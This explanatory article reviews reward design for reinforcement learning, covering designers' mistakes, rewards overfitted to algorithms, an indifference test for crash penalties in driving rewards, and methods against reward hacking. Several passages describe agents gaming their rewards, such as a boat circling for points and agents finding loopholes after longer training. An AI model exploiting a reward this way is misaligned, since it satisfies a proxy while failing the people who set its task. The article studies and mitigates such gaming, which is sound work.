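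A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, expresses the goal exactly, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it, but 97% of them added other incentives. When the researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward, 83% of the rewards produced the right behaviour with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% did with them in opposite corners.

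The main cause was that participants scored each situation separately. While designing their rewards, 83% ranked the situations by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

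A rough calculation with food nine steps from the water, the longest distance in that participant's grid, shows why. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. Eating earns 0.7 more per step, but the agent gets thirsty after about ten steps, so a meal gains about 7. The agent then walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps, each earning 1.3 less than staying, for a loss of 11.7. The 0.3 acts like a survival bonus the agent can collect without doing its task. Another participant pointed out this danger aloud but still chose a reward of 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty, which failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

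### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also overfit a reward to the algorithm and settings the designer used. The designer keeps a change because the agent learned better after it, but the improvement may depend on the discount factor, the size of each training update or the length of the test run. An agent with a different setup may learn badly from the same reward.

To measure this, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards in a version of the same grid, using one simple algorithm with several settings. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. During training with this reward, agents went without hunger for an average of about 47 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 6 when it was 0.99.

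When the researchers ranked all the rewards by results, the rankings for these two discounts agreed on about 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Rankings for different algorithms, based on 107 rewards written by participants, were mostly unrelated too. Each result averaged only ten runs, so random variation probably explains some of the disagreement. But a retest with 30 runs confirmed one of the largest gaps. The same reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with one standard algorithm and about 3 with another.

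Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards, because an earlier attempt clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure may be too high, because the required margin was only four steps per episode and a gap with any one of the algorithms was enough. Some gaps were far larger, however. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 steps per episode with one algorithm and submitted another that gave 0.2.

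Overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a reward tuned with one algorithm favours that algorithm. Both research groups recommend writing two rewards, one that measures the outcomes the designer wants and is used to judge the results, and one that helps the agent learn. The designer can then tune the training reward by trial and error without changing the definition of success.

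### The indifference test

A designer can find out how much risk a penalty permits before training anything. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a crash costs $X$ and leaving the car parked earns 0. If a trip ends in a crash with probability $q$, the expected return of driving is

$$(1-q) - qX,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below $1/(1+X)$. At exactly that crash rate, the reward gives driving and parking the same return, so Knox and colleagues call it the indifference point.

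| Crash penalty $X$ | Driving beats parking up to a crash rate of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 trips |
| 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the reward for a completed trip is 1 and the penalty for a crash is 100, driving is still worthwhile for a car that crashes on almost one trip in a hundred. A designer who would accept no more than one crash in a million trips needs a penalty of nearly a million.

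Most rewards also pay for partial trips or charge for waiting. If $G$ is the return of each outcome, the highest acceptable crash rate is

$$q^* = \frac{G_{\text{complete}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{complete}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

Knox and colleagues applied this test to a published reward for crossing an intersection. The reward is 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. They estimated a return of 0.8 for a four-second crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. The formula gives 1.8/10.9, or 0.165, so crossing has a higher expected return than waiting even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. More than half of that tolerance comes from the penalty for waiting. If waiting had a return of 0, the threshold would be about one crossing in 14.

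The test exposes a bad penalty, but the designer still has to decide what risk to accept. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so the terms need no separate weights. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at \$11.6 million. When a trip is worth \$20 and deaths are the only harm, driving is worthwhile if it causes fewer than about one death per 580,000 trips. Other terms are harder to price. Breaking traffic law can lead to fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and a passenger's fear when the car brakes late has no obvious price.

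### What the test found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues could estimate these returns for nine published driving rewards. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to the car that crashed. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes harm nobody.

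One reward for the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 for each metre of progress, subtracts 2 if the car moves fully out of its lane, and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway returns 501 and staying parked returns 0. Limiting crashes to one in 2,000 kilometres would require a crash penalty of about 2 million.

The other two rewards scored the parked car above the crash, but a car could still drive very dangerously and score as well as a parked one. It could crash every 0.11 kilometres under the intersection reward and every 1.02 kilometres under the other, stricter one. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that the second rate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

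These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is large enough to remain even if those assumptions are quite inaccurate. The figures also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. With a discount of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts only 5% as much as an immediate one, so at the start of a trip the penalty is even less of a deterrent to a later crash.

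A practical argument for small penalties is that large ones can stop an agent from learning to drive. If the collision penalty $X$ is 100, an agent that still crashes on one trip in five has an expected return of −19.2 from driving, so it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Driving has a positive expected return for this agent only if $X$ is below 4. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a better policy, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They did not test this, but it is consistent with a result from Chane-Sane and colleagues, whose walking robot learned nothing when every limit applied at full strength from the start.

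### Finding weights by asking for preferences

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) replaces trial and error with a fixed procedure. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters until the answers reach a basic objective. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways to save time. The designer then chooses a measurable quantity for each basic objective and draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others. An algorithm picks the lowest-cost set of reward terms that accounts for everything on the list. It can leave out a quantity if the set already accounts for all of that quantity's direct causes.

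The designer sets the weights by choosing between pairs of imaginary outcomes. Suppose a delivery company penalises its robot 1 point per kilojoule of energy and knows only that the right penalty per collision is between 0 and 1,024 points. The designer chooses between two trips, one of which uses 512 kJ more energy but has one fewer collision. Preferring the trip with fewer collisions means the penalty should be above 512. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to a width of 1.

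The same idea works with many terms. If $\Delta x$ lists the differences between two trips on every term, preferring the first trip means that the weights $w$ satisfy

$$w \cdot \Delta x \ge 0.$$

Each answer cuts away part of the set of possible weights, and the algorithm generates the next pair of trips so that the cut passes close to the centre of what remains. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, but only slowly with the precision required.

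The algorithm never repeats a question, so the answers can't contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also prevents the procedure from detecting a mistake. If the right penalty is 40 and the designer gets the first question wrong, the range becomes 512 to 1,024, and correct answers afterwards can only bring the estimate down to 512. Repeating a few questions would guard against this with little extra effort.

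The choice of terms can also go wrong. In Shi and Knox's example, peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) stands in for collisions, though a car could brush a cyclist without a spike in either. Replacing outcomes with their causes is also hard to reconcile with the earlier advice from Knox and colleagues to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. The framework is so far only theoretical, and Shi and Knox did not test it with people or train an agent on the resulting rewards.

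### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that the designer's reward will be wrong somewhere and treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent considers many possible true rewards and favours those that would explain why the designer wrote this one for the training environment. In unfamiliar situations, it then acts cautiously, taking into account the rewards that remain plausible.

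Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot in a building without stairs and includes no term for them. An ordinary agent gives stairs a weight of 0. Inverse reward design leaves the weight uncertain, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in that building. If a route with stairs saves 5 but the true penalty for using them could plausibly be 10, a cautious robot takes another route. If the training building had contained stairs that the robot used freely, the omission would be some evidence that the designer didn't mind.

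Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the approach can reduce side effects and reward hacking. A cautious agent will probably also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless. Booth and colleagues' study of real designers supports the premise, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts of the grid but failed in others.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people design rewards for grid worlds, either separately for each environment or for all of them at once. An algorithm then inferred a common reward from the separate ones.

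*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that searches for new environments in which the current reward might fail, so that the designer can correct it early. The method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how hard they looked. In one case, a simulated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a scene that a designer looking for difficult tests would probably have skipped. The designer in these experiments was simulated and had access to the true weights, so the results don't show how well people would correct their rewards.

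### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Another option is to keep the written reward but give it less weight where it seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) judges unreliability by disagreement among several networks that estimate the long-term value of the same action, and by disagreement among annotators who rate it. If three annotators all rate an action 8, the standard deviation is 0 and their ratings give no reason to discount its reward. If they rate it 2, 8 and 8, the standard deviation is 3.5, so the agent gives that action's reward less weight.

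Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots. The annotators were simulated too, so the result is little evidence about human disagreement.

The method assumes that errors in the reward are largest where uncertainty is high. An omitted term can easily break that assumption. If none of the annotators thinks about collisions, they can all give a dangerous shortcut the same high rating. The networks may also come to agree about an exploit, such as the boat's circling for points in CoastRunners, once the agent has repeated it often enough.

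### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes a reward as code, and a simulator trains agents on it. The model then receives the results and writes an improved version. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on rewards for user-specified robot behaviours, cites several successors. REvolve adds human feedback, R* searches for both the structure of the reward and its parameters, and Auto MC-Reward writes rewards for Minecraft.

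This kind of search can try far more rewards than a person can, but it still needs a measure of success to decide which result is best. If that measure omits collisions, the search will not favour rewards that include a collision penalty, and may drop a penalty that slows the robot down. The search can also overfit. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually settle the reward first and tune the rest of the training setup afterwards, which may give worse results than tuning both together. Human feedback, as in REvolve, can catch faults that the score misses, if the people giving it can see them.

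### Checks before and after training

A missing term has a weight of zero, so the easiest check is to list who and what the agent can affect, then compare the list with the reward. Knox and colleagues' list for driving includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A reward that covers progress but not the passengers' experience may produce a car that accelerates and brakes harshly. The list also helps to find overlapping terms. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, so together they may give it more weight than the designer intended.

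During training, a designer can log each term separately, along with anything on the list that the reward omits. When Pan and colleagues gave their traffic agents finer control, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same, so logging the proxy alone would not have shown the decline. Logged returns also help to locate a fault. If a policy that often crashes has a higher return than a careful one, the reward is wrong, but if it has a lower return, the training has failed to find the better policy. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely rewarded habits such as staying in the centre of the lane. Only three of those eight reported the return, so readers of the other five couldn't easily tell whether the reward or the training had caused a crash.

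Calculating a few returns by hand before training can reveal serious mistakes, as comparing the crash with the parked car did for seven of nine rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest a test for after training, in which the designer takes an episode with bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates both returns. If the original episode has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

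Comparing outcomes by hand can also reveal flaws in reward terms that look reasonable. For example, if a taxi is rewarded for the fraction of the route it completes, stopping halfway on every trip scores the same as completing half the trips and cancelling the rest, though most passengers would prefer the cancellations. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses such comparisons to score how well a reward matches a person's preferences, and warns that the score can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

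Varying the weights shows whether a result depends on a lucky choice of weights, but only if the designer knows how much results vary by chance. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combined scores for correct syntax, readability and fidelity to the description, and subtracted 1 for an invalid diagram. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with quality averaged over valid diagrams only.

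| Weights | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, first program | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| Equal, second program | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Syntax weighted 3 to 1 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Readability weighted 3 to 1 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Fidelity weighted 3 to 1 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Rombach and colleagues conclude that giving one kind of quality more weight does not improve it. For this model, each such weighting gave a lower score on the favoured term than the second program did with equal weights. But a larger Qwen model improved in readability from 0.923 to 0.946 when that term had more weight.

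The two rows with equal weights use mathematically identical rewards, yet their syntax scores differ by 0.057. When the researchers started from a version of Llama without earlier training on diagrams, the two scores were 0.839 and 0.664. With one training run per setting, even a large difference may have little to do with the weights. A designer should repeat training with the same weights several times before comparing different ones.

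Finally, a reward that passed these checks with a weak agent needs testing again when the agent improves, because Pan and colleagues found that behaviour can change suddenly as models grow. Longer training may have a similar effect. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually tune a reward on short runs and then train the final agent for longer, which gives it time to find loopholes that didn't appear during tuning. The indifference test shows how a fault can stay hidden. With a crash penalty of 100, an agent that crashes on one trip in five does best to stay parked, so early tests may show no crashes. Once it crashes on only one trip in 200, the designer finds out that driving at that crash rate earns a higher return than staying parked.
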